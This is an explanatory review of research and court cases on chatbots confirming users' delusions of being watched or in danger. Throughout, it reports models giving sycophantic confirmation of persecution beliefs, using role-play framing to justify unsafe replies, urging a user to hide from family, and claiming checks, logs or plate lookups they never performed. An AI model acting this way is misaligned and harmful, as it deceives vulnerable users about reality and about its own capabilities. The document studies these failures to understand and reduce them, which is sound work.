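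These results may conflict less than they seem to, because thinking harder can expose the machine's mistake in some tasks but not in others. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so someone who keeps thinking can discover that the machine is wrong, but they can't check a prediction about next year's investments that way. A claim that a neighbour is watching the house is more like the prediction. Careful thinkers could still ask how the machine would know, but none of these studies tested whether they are more likely to do so.

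Two studies found opposite results for actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against a favoured belief. Cau and Spano had 159 people predict strangers' incomes, most of them with AI help, and the open-minded participants were more accurate and rejected good advice less often. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), where people judged AI responses in a writing task, open-minded participants were less accurate. This may be because openness to another view helps when the adviser is good and hurts when it is not. If so, open-mindedness would be a poor defence against a chatbot that is confidently wrong.

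### Confidence, expertise and AI literacy

People are easier to persuade when they are unsure of their answer. Jones and colleagues estimated how often a chatbot would talk people out of their first answer, depending on how sure they had been.

| First answer | Persuaded when 50% sure | Persuaded when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

Confidence helped people keep right answers more than wrong ones, but 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites similar evidence that students with less confidence in their abilities rely more on AI. People who consult a chatbot about their private lives probably tend to be unsure too, since a woman who is certain that nobody is following her has little reason to ask.

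Self-rated knowledge of a subject did little to protect people from over-trust in two sets of studies. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more expert gave more accurate first answers and were more confident in them, but the chatbot persuaded them as often as it persuaded other participants. Steyvers and colleagues found that self-described knowledge of a topic did not help people judge a model's answers. Both results rest on self-ratings, and few participants claimed advanced knowledge, so they are weak evidence about specialists.

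Knowing about AI may not do much to prevent over-trust either. Cau and Spano found that people with higher AI literacy thought more highly of their own performance, but that doesn't mean they knew when to doubt the machine.

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the effect of statistical knowledge on trust can depend on the stakes. In the study, 1,921 people in 20 countries took a 14-question statistics test and rated from 0 to 5 how likely they would be to trust or recommend algorithms in 12 imagined situations. Half had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and half had high stakes, such as hiring staff or deciding which patients to treat first. When the description included a line about the algorithm's method and accuracy, people with perfect test scores rated the low-stakes uses about 0.6 points higher than people with no right answers did,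 and the high-stakes uses about 0.6 points lower. Statistically literate people thus seem to ask for more before trusting an algorithm with something important, which is sensible. But the situations were imaginary, and participants never found out whether the algorithms were right.

People more familiar with data and algorithms showed more trust in both kinds of situation, by about 0.55 points for each point on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues found no such effect, but they asked whether people believed a particular statement about themselves. Someone can be happy to let an algorithm sort their email without believing what it predicts about their character.

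### Age, country and attachment

Older people reported slightly less trust in both studies. A 50-year age difference corresponded to about one point less trust on Lee's seven-point scale and 0.3 points less on the five-point scale in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*. That paper also cites earlier research in which older people trusted such systems more. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, which measured how far people moved towards advice, found no independent effect of age.

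National differences were small too. Trust was lower than in Armenia, the study's reference country, by 0.24 points in Japan, 0.16 in the United Kingdom and 0.12 in the United States. The other 16 countries did not differ reliably from Armenia. The researchers recruited through social media and excluded more than a thousand people who gave incomplete answers. The average participant was 26, so these figures describe young internet users more than national populations.

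Ratings like these don't reliably predict what people would do. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and participants learned the right answer each time. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question, which they had been especially unsure about.

*Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026), a Chinese study of attachment style, measured behaviour by giving 196 people a weight-guessing task like the one Logg and colleagues used, with advice from an AI or a human. People with more attachment anxiety, a persistent fear that those close to them will reject or leave them, relied more on the AI's advice than less anxious people did, but no more on the human's. People with attachment avoidance, a discomfort with depending on others, showed no clear preference.

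Shu and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to anxious people because it seems objective and cannot reject them. This is plausible, but the experiment's task, guessing a stranger's weight, carries little risk of rejection. Following the advice more closely may also have improved the guesses, so the experiment shows greater reliance but does not show over-trust. The explanation would be easier to test with questions anxious people may bring to a chatbot, such as whether a partner is about to leave them.

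### Circumstances and temporary states

A person's circumstances can change within a week, much faster than their traits. Two features of ordinary chatbot use appear to raise the risk of over-trust for almost anyone.

Lack of feedback is one circumstance in which people over-trust machines. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues chose questions that participants had answered correctly and with confidence. At the end, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. When participants got feedback on the earlier questions, the chatbot persuaded 67% of them if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. People without feedback had often resisted the chatbot's earlier false claims, but this did not make them warier of it later. Someone who asks a machine about a hidden enemy also gets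 no feedback on whether its answer is right.

People also trust an assistant more readily when they converse with it. In the same experiment, some participants saw only a line stating the assistant's answer. Among those given feedback, this line persuaded 25% when the assistant had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one, far fewer than the conversations did. In a later experiment, chatbots persuaded people in 83% of discussions, compared with 65% for human advisers. Participants did not know in advance which kind of adviser they had, but nearly all of those with a chatbot recognised it as one. The chatbots' messages were about four times as long as the humans'.

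Shaw and Nave tested only one temporary condition, time pressure, by giving some people 30 seconds per puzzle. These people consulted the AI slightly less than those without a limit (on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6%). But they were worse at solving puzzles themselves, so when they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one.

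Shu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that a temporary state can increase reliance on AI. In their second experiment, they primed 248 people to feel secure, anxious or avoidant about attachment before the same guessing task. The results again linked attachment anxiety to greater use of the AI's advice. If that holds up, a painful breakup might temporarily make someone rely on AI the way a person who has always feared rejection does.

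None of these experiments tested people who were grieving, isolated, short of sleep, on drugs or becoming manic. The argument that people in these states are more likely to over-trust machines is based on how each state affects people in general.

Grief and isolation can both leave someone with a strong need for company and fewer people to talk to. An isolated person may also have nobody to offer an ordinary explanation, such as that the van belongs to the plumber next door. The attachment experiment is consistent with this, but it only briefly brought a feeling to mind, which is very different from losing a husband.

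People who are short of sleep reason less well, and in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who reasoned less well followed more wrong answers. But that experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that a person becomes more trusting after sleeping badly.

**Drug use.** Cannabis and stimulants can cause suspicious thoughts on their own, so a user may already hold a false belief when the conversation starts. It can be hard to tell afterwards how much the chatbot's replies contributed to that belief.

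**Emerging mania.** Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood, often with little need for sleep, inflated confidence and sometimes delusions. It can keep someone typing all night, so very heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness as well as a possible cause of harm. A manic person's confidence might make them hard to argue with, but it doesn't stop them from believing a chatbot that agrees with them.

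### Predicting who will be harmed

The studies described here measured ratings, guesses and puzzle answers, and most traits made only a modest difference to those measures. None of the studies followed people to see who came to harm. A rare harm is much harder to predict than such responses, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is seriously harmed, and that a questionnaire flags a tenth of users who are three times as likely to be harmed as everyone else. Among a million users, 100 will be harmed. The questionnaire flags 100,000 people, of whom 25 are harmed and 99,975 are not. The other 75 people who are harmed are not flagged, so a warning shown only to the flagged group would not reach them.

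The same arithmetic helps explain why several documented cases involved people with no psychiatric history. Such a history could raise the risk considerably and still be absent in many victims, because most users don't have one. A history also records only past diagnoses, and a first episode of mania or psychosis can happen to someone who has never seen a psychiatrist. A man who would have passed any screening in January may have slept three hours a night for a week by March, and he would score much the same on a personality questionnaire both times.

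## Why chatbots tell users they are watched or in danger

A chatbot in an ordinary chat window can tell a user that someone is watching his house, even though it has no camera there and no record of who parked outside. It produces this claim as it does any other sentence, by continuing the text it has been given.

### How a suspicion becomes a statement of fact

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has seen the same grey van twice and that his phone cut out during a call, and asks whether someone is watching him. The model predicts a likely reply from his message and everything earlier in the conversation. A likely reply could be a list of ordinary reasons why a van might park in the same street twice, or it could be "this pattern is consistent with surveillance". If the model gives the second reply, it becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. After ten exchanges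 like this, the conversation may contain several statements by the chatbot that treat the watcher as real, and the continuation that best fits them is another such statement.

Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning. It helps a chatbot keep to a style or remember the details of a project. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that models give more weight to material from a conversation as it accumulates, and that this material can sometimes override what they learned in training. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the start of a conversation. Some models can now take in more than a million tokens, and when a chatbot also has stored memory, a user's suspicion can shape its replies for months.

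Nicholls and colleagues, mainly at the City University of New York and King's College London, tested this effect directly. One of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a long conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant. The researchers then gave the transcript to five other models as if each had written the chatbot's replies, and added a new message from Lee. Each model answered that message with none of the earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116.

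Google's Gemini 3 Pro denied that it was transmitting thoughts into Lee's mind when it had no conversation history, but said that it was when given the full history. Lee also asked for help with a letter telling his family about the simulation. Gemini advised against sending it and warned that his relatives might try to "reset him, medicate him, or lock him down". A worried family might well take Lee to a doctor, but in the story that was a threat, which gave him a reason to hide from the people most likely to help him.

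### When the chatbot is writing fiction and the user is not

Models learn from police advice and news reports, but also from spy thrillers and ghost stories, and the wording of a message influences which kind of text they produce. In a thriller, a suspicious van usually does belong to someone spying. A person who is really frightened will use many of the same words as a thriller, so he may unintentionally prompt the model to write fiction.

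Nicholls and colleagues saw this most clearly in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which often did it without any earlier conversation. When Lee wrote that his reflection was a malevolent entity, Grok confirmed the haunting and told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward. Grok writes out some reasoning before it answers. Before its most harmful replies, it sometimes wrote there that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was.

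Small changes in wording could have a large effect. When Lee said he was in love and asked whether Grok felt the same, it answered that it had no emotions. The researchers then tried a version of the message that called the model "Anima", its name in the long transcript, and mentioned discoveries the two had shared, and Grok said it loved him. They ran such variations only as an informal check, but the result suggests why a detailed, heartfelt message could get a worse answer than a plain question.

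A model can also use role-play to justify a reply that safety training would otherwise discourage. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations to newer models and read the reasoning of one, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. It often classed the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play, and therefore as allowed. In one case it wrote that it "shouldn't claim I am actually sentient in a scientific sense", but that within the narrative it was alive through the user's love. Written reasoning may not fully explain a model's answer, but here it contained the distinction the user needed, between the story and scientific fact, and the reply could leave that out.

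Users can lose track of the distinction between fiction and reality too. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Three of the 19 felt that someone was watching them. A sentence such as "the men outside work for them" reads the same in a story as in a warning, and nothing on the screen shows when the conversation has moved from one to the other.

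### Claims to have checked

A chatbot without the right tools could truthfully say that it can't see the van. But Nicholls and colleagues cite research finding that models rarely signal the limits of their competence and can sound expert even when they lack reliable knowledge. Some replies even describe checks that never took place. When Lee claimed to be an administrator of the simulation, Grok replied, "Sync verified: 100%. Your ascension logs match the handover protocol", although there were no logs. Gemini correctly denied that it was transmitting thoughts, but it called this a "diagnostic result" when it had run no diagnostic.

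Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs includes a category for messages in which a chatbot implies access, actions or commitments that it cannot plausibly have. A chatbot's claim that it had read its maker's internal logs, or had alerted the staff, would belong there unless it had tools for doing so. Such a claim is more dangerous than a bare "yes" because the invented logs seem to explain how the chatbot could know. Without that explanation, a careful user might discount the answer.

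It's hard to say how common these claims are. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages, and its labels for this category agreed with human judgments barely more than expected by chance (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The human raters' agreement with each other was only 0.45. One likely reason is that a transcript doesn't always show which tools a chatbot had, so a reader can't be sure that "I've reported this" is false.

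### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The cases so far come from role-play or from people who had already come to harm. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use in conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three possible harms: distorting the user's view of reality, making moral judgments on the user's behalf, and taking over decisions or actions that should reflect the user's own values. It also summarized the conversations, and software grouped similar ones together. To protect privacy, the researchers worked mainly from descriptions of these groups.

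Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. "Potential" means the chatbot did something that could mislead the user, such as confirming a government plot, whether or not the user believed it. Signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The search for these signs also covered conversations with only moderate potential, so the two figures don't show that most severe cases ended in a false belief.

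Both rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that at the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The share was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

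In one group of severe cases, users talked with Claude about surveillance and persecution, typically for 30 to 50 exchanges or more. They brought up technical glitches, social media activity, incidents at work and coincidences of timing. Claude treated these as proof of coordinated plots by relatives, colleagues, criminals or intelligence services, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". Users asked "am I crazy?" and took each confirmation as further proof. Claude seldom questioned whether the story was plausible or suggested talking to a professional, and was inconsistent when it did.

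To find out how chatbots distort reality, the researchers had Opus 4.5 code 132 group descriptions covering 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with what the user already believed. False precision came second, and outright invention was much less common. In most of these conversations, then, Claude treated as certain something the user already suspected. That may not be true of every chatbot, since Grok and Gemini added much new material to Lee's delusion.

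The most common subject of distortion was what other people think or feel, where the chatbot has only the user's account to go on.

Potential for harm was more common when users deferred to the AI as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were in a vulnerable state. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with deference and attachment. These correlations could run both ways. A man whose chatbot has just agreed that there is a plot against him has a new reason to be distressed and to depend on it. The same model also rated the user's state and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation may have scored high on both.

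Some users acted on their beliefs. In one group of about 50 cases, which included beliefs about surveillance by police or intelligence services, people sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most said they still believed what they had acted on, and did not express regret.

### How far to trust a model's count

Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could change the figures substantially. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is about 1,140. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of them. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with those of humans, and more than 95% were within one level on the four-level scale. But by this measure, a moderate case rated as severe counts as agreement. The researchers say the method gives a broad picture and not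 precise rates.

Other errors lead to undercounting. The first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and someone who acts on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it missed beliefs that built up over several.

A rater reading a transcript has no more access to the facts than the chatbot had. Some users in the persecution group may have been right about part of what they reported, and no classifier could tell which users those were. The figures are therefore less reliable as a count of false beliefs. But Claude had no grounds for saying "100% certain", even in the cases where somebody really was following the user.

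Nicholls and colleagues mention a seemingly similar figure from OpenAI, which estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell in a given week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot's replies could mislead. The Claude figures also come from one company's product, and about 60% of the conversations used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

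### Does training reward agreement?

Much of chatbots' sycophancy probably comes from how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. People compare possible replies, and a second program, called a preference model, learns to predict which ones they like. Companies then train the chatbot further to give replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to like replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* refers to growing evidence that such training can make models agree with users who are wrong.

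Users' ratings fit this account. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three harms. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's guidance in ways they seemed to regret. Unlike people who regret a message they sent, people who have come to believe in a plot don't know that something went wrong, because they think the chatbot helped them see it.

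The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they do not prove that users like being misled. A frightened user may have clicked thumbs-up because the replies were patient and kind, and he saw no equally kind reply in which the chatbot admitted it could not know whether he was being watched or in danger.

The researchers also tested a preference model directly. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite a harmful reply, such as confirmation of a dubious claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. A standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then chose the best reply from larger and larger sets. If it favoured harmful replies, their share of its choices should have grown with the size of the sets. The share hardly changed in either direction, so the preference model did little to cause or reduce the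 problem. Training on ratings remains a plausible source of sycophancy in general, but the experiment gives no sign that this preference model pushed Claude towards confirming plots.

A chatbot can agree with users without flattering them. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from accepting a delusional premise, and found that the two did not reliably go together. Several of the most damaging replies contained no praise. For example, a chatbot that replies "which nights does the van come?" hasn't complimented the user or said "yes", but it has accepted that someone is watching them.

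A chatbot can tell users they will be watched even while flattering them. In the chat logs of the 19 harmed users, a chatbot told one person that they would be interviewed, "Monitored (a little)", validated and eventually trusted. Moore and colleagues quote this as an example of a chatbot claiming that others admire the user. The chatbot was also predicting surveillance and presenting it as a sign of the user's importance.

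### How models respond to users with delusions

Several groups have built tests that put many models through the same conversations. Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model plays a trusting and easily influenced "seeker". Higher scores are safer. The Decoder reported that in early results from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Psychosis-bench, introduced in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), uses 12-turn scenarios based on reported cases. The paper found that models tended to perpetuate delusions and attributed much of this to sycophancy.

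Simulated users may not behave like real ones. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two of the researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated messages for distress and delusional content. This is a sensible check, but a conversation can still be unrealistic when each message in it is believable.

Nicholls and colleagues had a human write Lee's part and human raters judge the replies without knowing which model had written each one. The raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, including accepting the delusion and adding to it, and on four protective ones, including challenging it and suggesting outside help.

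| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The models fell into two distinct groups, and the conversation history widened the gap between them. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it, and Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok started at 1.65, so it had less room to get worse. GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 once it had the first 50 turns, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. It used Lee's earlier statements as evidence about his health. One reply brought up his remark that the chatbot was the only thing he was still certain of, and called this a warning sign.

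Claude often broke off the story, admitted that the earlier replies had been wrong and urged Lee to contact someone. It also told him "I'm very good at reflecting your framework back to you", which comes close to saying that it had no information about the world beyond what he had typed. But when given the full history, it assured Lee in one reply that his awakening and his log of evidence were real, while warning him against recruiting followers.

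The study has only one reply per model for each combination of message and history, and only one invented patient. Lee's history also became more extreme as it grew longer, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues tested newer models on 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and harm. Each model wrote the next reply after every user message, and GPT-5.1 judged the replies. In the category covering delusional content, which includes endorsing a user's delusion, the original chatbots' replies scored 86.2% and GPT-5.4's scored 15.6%.

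That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked these stretches for their harmful replies. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3%. The still-large fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is the fairer measure of how far OpenAI's models have improved. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the replies the researchers checked for this, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations.

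Other models improved less consistently. A version of Grok 4.20 produced delusional content at a rate of about 70%. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger and newer model than Claude Haiku 4.5, expressed affection or a special bond with the user about twice as often (27.0% against 13.6%). Having a model reason longer before answering made little difference. Companies have since released newer models, but later models in the same family were sometimes worse, so a user can't assume that the latest one is safer.

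The two studies seem to disagree about long conversations. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models they tested became more protective with more conversation history, while Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 became less protective. Adding 100 earlier messages raised its rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after accounting for similar replies already in the conversation. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user mentioned suicide rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

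Their starting points may explain some of this. Lee's first message arrived with no context, so a little history helped a good model recognise that he was ill. The shortest conversations in *DelusionEval* already had up to 20 messages, and more history may mainly have made models more likely to go along with the story. Claude's safety score may show the same pattern, since it rose from 1.96 to 2.79 with the first 50 turns and then fell to 2.47 with all 116. That is a small drop in a single test, so this explanation is only a possibility.

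Products can also behave differently from the models inside them. Most of these tests send messages through a programming interface, without the hidden instructions and memory that a chat app adds. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both ways in 56 conversations and found large differences. In the chat app, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did. Nicholls and colleagues add that a model's behaviour had reversed when the same audit retested it two months later.

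Responses are easier to score when the user's belief is certainly false, such as Lee's belief in a power to edit reality, because a model can earn points by contradicting it. When a user worries about a grey van, the model has no grounds for either alarm or reassurance. A model trained to do well on cases like Lee's might learn to tell someone with a real stalker that nobody is following them. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) comes closer to this problem with a simulated user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. Over 30 daily messages, he moves from mildly odd experiences and suspicious questions about technology towards psychosis. The researchers sent the same messages to 15 models. On the last day, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation without answering.

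## How repeated confirmation turns a suspicion into a conviction

Some people try to check when a chatbot tells them they are in danger. Adam Hourican, who armed himself with a knife and a hammer and waited for assassins, checked and became more certain. The BBC reported his case in May 2026, drawing on his recordings of many of the conversations, and Hiru News carries the full report.

### What Hourican's checks could test

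Hourican, a father in his 50s who lives alone, downloaded Grok out of curiosity. He says he became "hooked" on talking to Ani, a Grok character with a woman's voice, after his cat died in early August 2025. Ani came across as very kind. Within days it told him that it could feel and that he could help it reach full consciousness. It also said that its maker, xAI, was watching them both.

Ani claimed to have read xAI's meeting logs and described a meeting where staff had discussed Hourican. It listed the people present, from well-known executives to junior employees. He looked up the names, found that they belonged to real people, and took this as evidence that the story was true. Ani then said xAI was paying a company in Northern Ireland to follow him, and the company it named was also real.

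| What Ani told him | What he could confirm | What he could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Named xAI staff had discussed him at a meeting | The people existed | That the meeting took place |
| A local company was following him | The company existed | That xAI had hired it |
| The drone over his house belonged to that company | A drone was there, and he filmed it | Who was flying it |
| People were on their way to silence him | Nothing, because the street was empty | |

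By searching, he could check whether Ani had made up the names, but not whether those people had ever discussed him, because the results would have been the same either way.

Real names are about as likely in a story a language model has made up as in a true one, because a name that turns up in a web search could also have been in the model's training data. The names understandably impressed him, though. Few outsiders would know the names of junior staff at xAI, so a stranger in a pub who knew them might well have inside information.

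The drone and the phone were different because they happened outside the conversation. Hourican says a large drone hovered over his house for two weeks. Then his phone passcode suddenly stopped working, locking him out. "I can't get my head around that at all", he told the BBC, adding that it had fuelled everything that followed. Both events were odd, and it was reasonable to want an explanation, but nothing connected either one to xAI except Ani's story. Once he believed a company was watching the house, he had a ready explanation for anything strange that happened there.

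Late one night in mid-August, Ani told Hourican that people were coming to silence him and shut Ani down. He picked up a hammer, played a song to psych himself up and went outside, where he found nobody. He told the BBC that if a van had happened to be parked there, he would have smashed its front window with the hammer. Going outside was the one check that could have clearly contradicted the story, and it did, but he kept believing it. He came out of the belief slowly, weeks later, after he started reading about other people with similar experiences.

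xAI did not respond to the BBC's request for comment.

### Putting the question back to the chatbot

ChatGPT led Allan Brooks, a Canadian, to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to The New York Times, he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept telling him the discovery was real. Each answer came from the same model reading the same conversation, so the later answers gave him no more reason to believe in the discovery than the first had.

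Brooks had an advantage over Hourican because his claim was about mathematics. He eventually took it to Google's Gemini, which had no access to the earlier conversation and told him the claim was almost certainly false. A second chatbot could help because models learn a great deal of mathematics in training, but they learn nothing there about who is flying a drone over a particular house.

Brooks's story later helped a man called James, who was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the newspaper's article about Brooks (Michigan Public, 2026). A few paragraphs in, James recognised what had happened to him. He sent the article to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he had been drawn in. Both men now moderate a support group that Brooks helped to found.

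Two lawsuits describe users who believed they were under surveillance. In one, filed in March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, who had killed himself the previous October. The complaint alleges that Gemini told Jonathan that federal agents were watching him, and that when he sent a photograph of a car's number plate, Gemini pretended to look it up and said the car belonged to the people following him. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times, and that AI models are not perfect.

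If the allegation is accurate, Jonathan Gavalas was sensible to photograph the license plate, because a registration record could have shown whose car it was. But he asked a chatbot that could not look up registration records, so he got another part of the story, presented as the result of a check.

The second suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that a printer at home was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings and was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

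These accounts come from plaintiffs, who naturally quote the exchanges that support their case. Even a complete transcript would not show what either man would have believed if he had never used a chatbot.

### What the chat logs contain

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 users, which gives a broader view than single cases. They found the users through an online survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The logs contain 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. Of the chats where the researchers could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o.

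The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for things that users and chatbots did, which they later cut to 28. One code marks messages in which a chatbot dismisses evidence against the user's preferred story. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match.

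More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attached grand significance to the user or to what they were discussing, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. Some of these shares are probably too high. Human raters checked 280 randomly chosen messages, each against one code. Gemini labeled 49 of them as matches, while a majority of the raters found a match in only 25.

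These percentages describe the logs as a whole, so they can't show what a chatbot said before a belief became firm. The summaries of individual logs give some idea of the order of events. Several logs began with ordinary requests or fiction. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, received a wrong explanation from the chatbot and came to believe they had invented a way to see the future. When this user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them.

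One log resembles Hourican's case. The user was discussing with a chatbot whether AI could be sentient, and shared articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested it could not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". In that story, the lack of public evidence is a sign of the cover-up.

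Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs. They wanted to know whether a delusional message from one side made later delusional messages more likely, and for how long. In their statistical model, each such message gives a push that fades with every turn. The chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion depends on the pushes that remain:

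log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own earlier messages. The two β values are the strengths of these influences. A matching equation describes the chatbot's next message. Because the influences add up, frequent delusional messages can together have a strong influence even if each has a weak one.

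| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average push in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An average effect of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and an effect of 1.09 multiplies them by about 3. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but that effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier statements had the largest total effect, which fits the explanation that a model continues whatever story is already in its conversation. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user's first push.

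The researchers also fitted a version in which chatbots had no influence on users, and it matched the logs much worse. This is the best evidence so far that users and chatbots influence each other, but it isn't proof. A chatbot's messages could help predict a user's later messages because something else drives both. For example, if a man is becoming manic, his ideas may grow stranger by the hour, and the chatbot's replies may grow stranger in response.

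Labelling errors could produce the same pattern. According to human raters, about a third of the user messages that the program labelled delusional were not, and the program missed a fifth of the user messages that were delusional. Suppose it misses a user's delusional message but correctly labels the chatbot's reply, which echoes the delusion. The reply's label will then help predict the user's next message because it reflects what the user already believed, even if the reply changed nothing. Mehta and colleagues note that their model does not account for labelling errors. It is unclear how much of the apparent influence these errors explain.

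### A simulated user who reasons correctly

Chandra and colleagues built a simple simulation in which agreement alone produces a spiral. The simulated user has one question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous, and at first considers yes and no equally likely. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
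2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it chooses whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
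4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule and begins the next round.

In the basic version, she assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth, so each report changes her odds by a factor of (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5. One report that vaccines are dangerous takes her from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a sixth to 92%. Once such reports outnumber the others by twelve, she is over 99% sure.

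The spiral comes from the link between the first and third steps. At 60%, she is more likely to say that vaccines are dangerous, so a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to give her evidence that they are, which makes her more likely to say it again. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular. If she leans towards the truth early on, it will push her that way just as readily.

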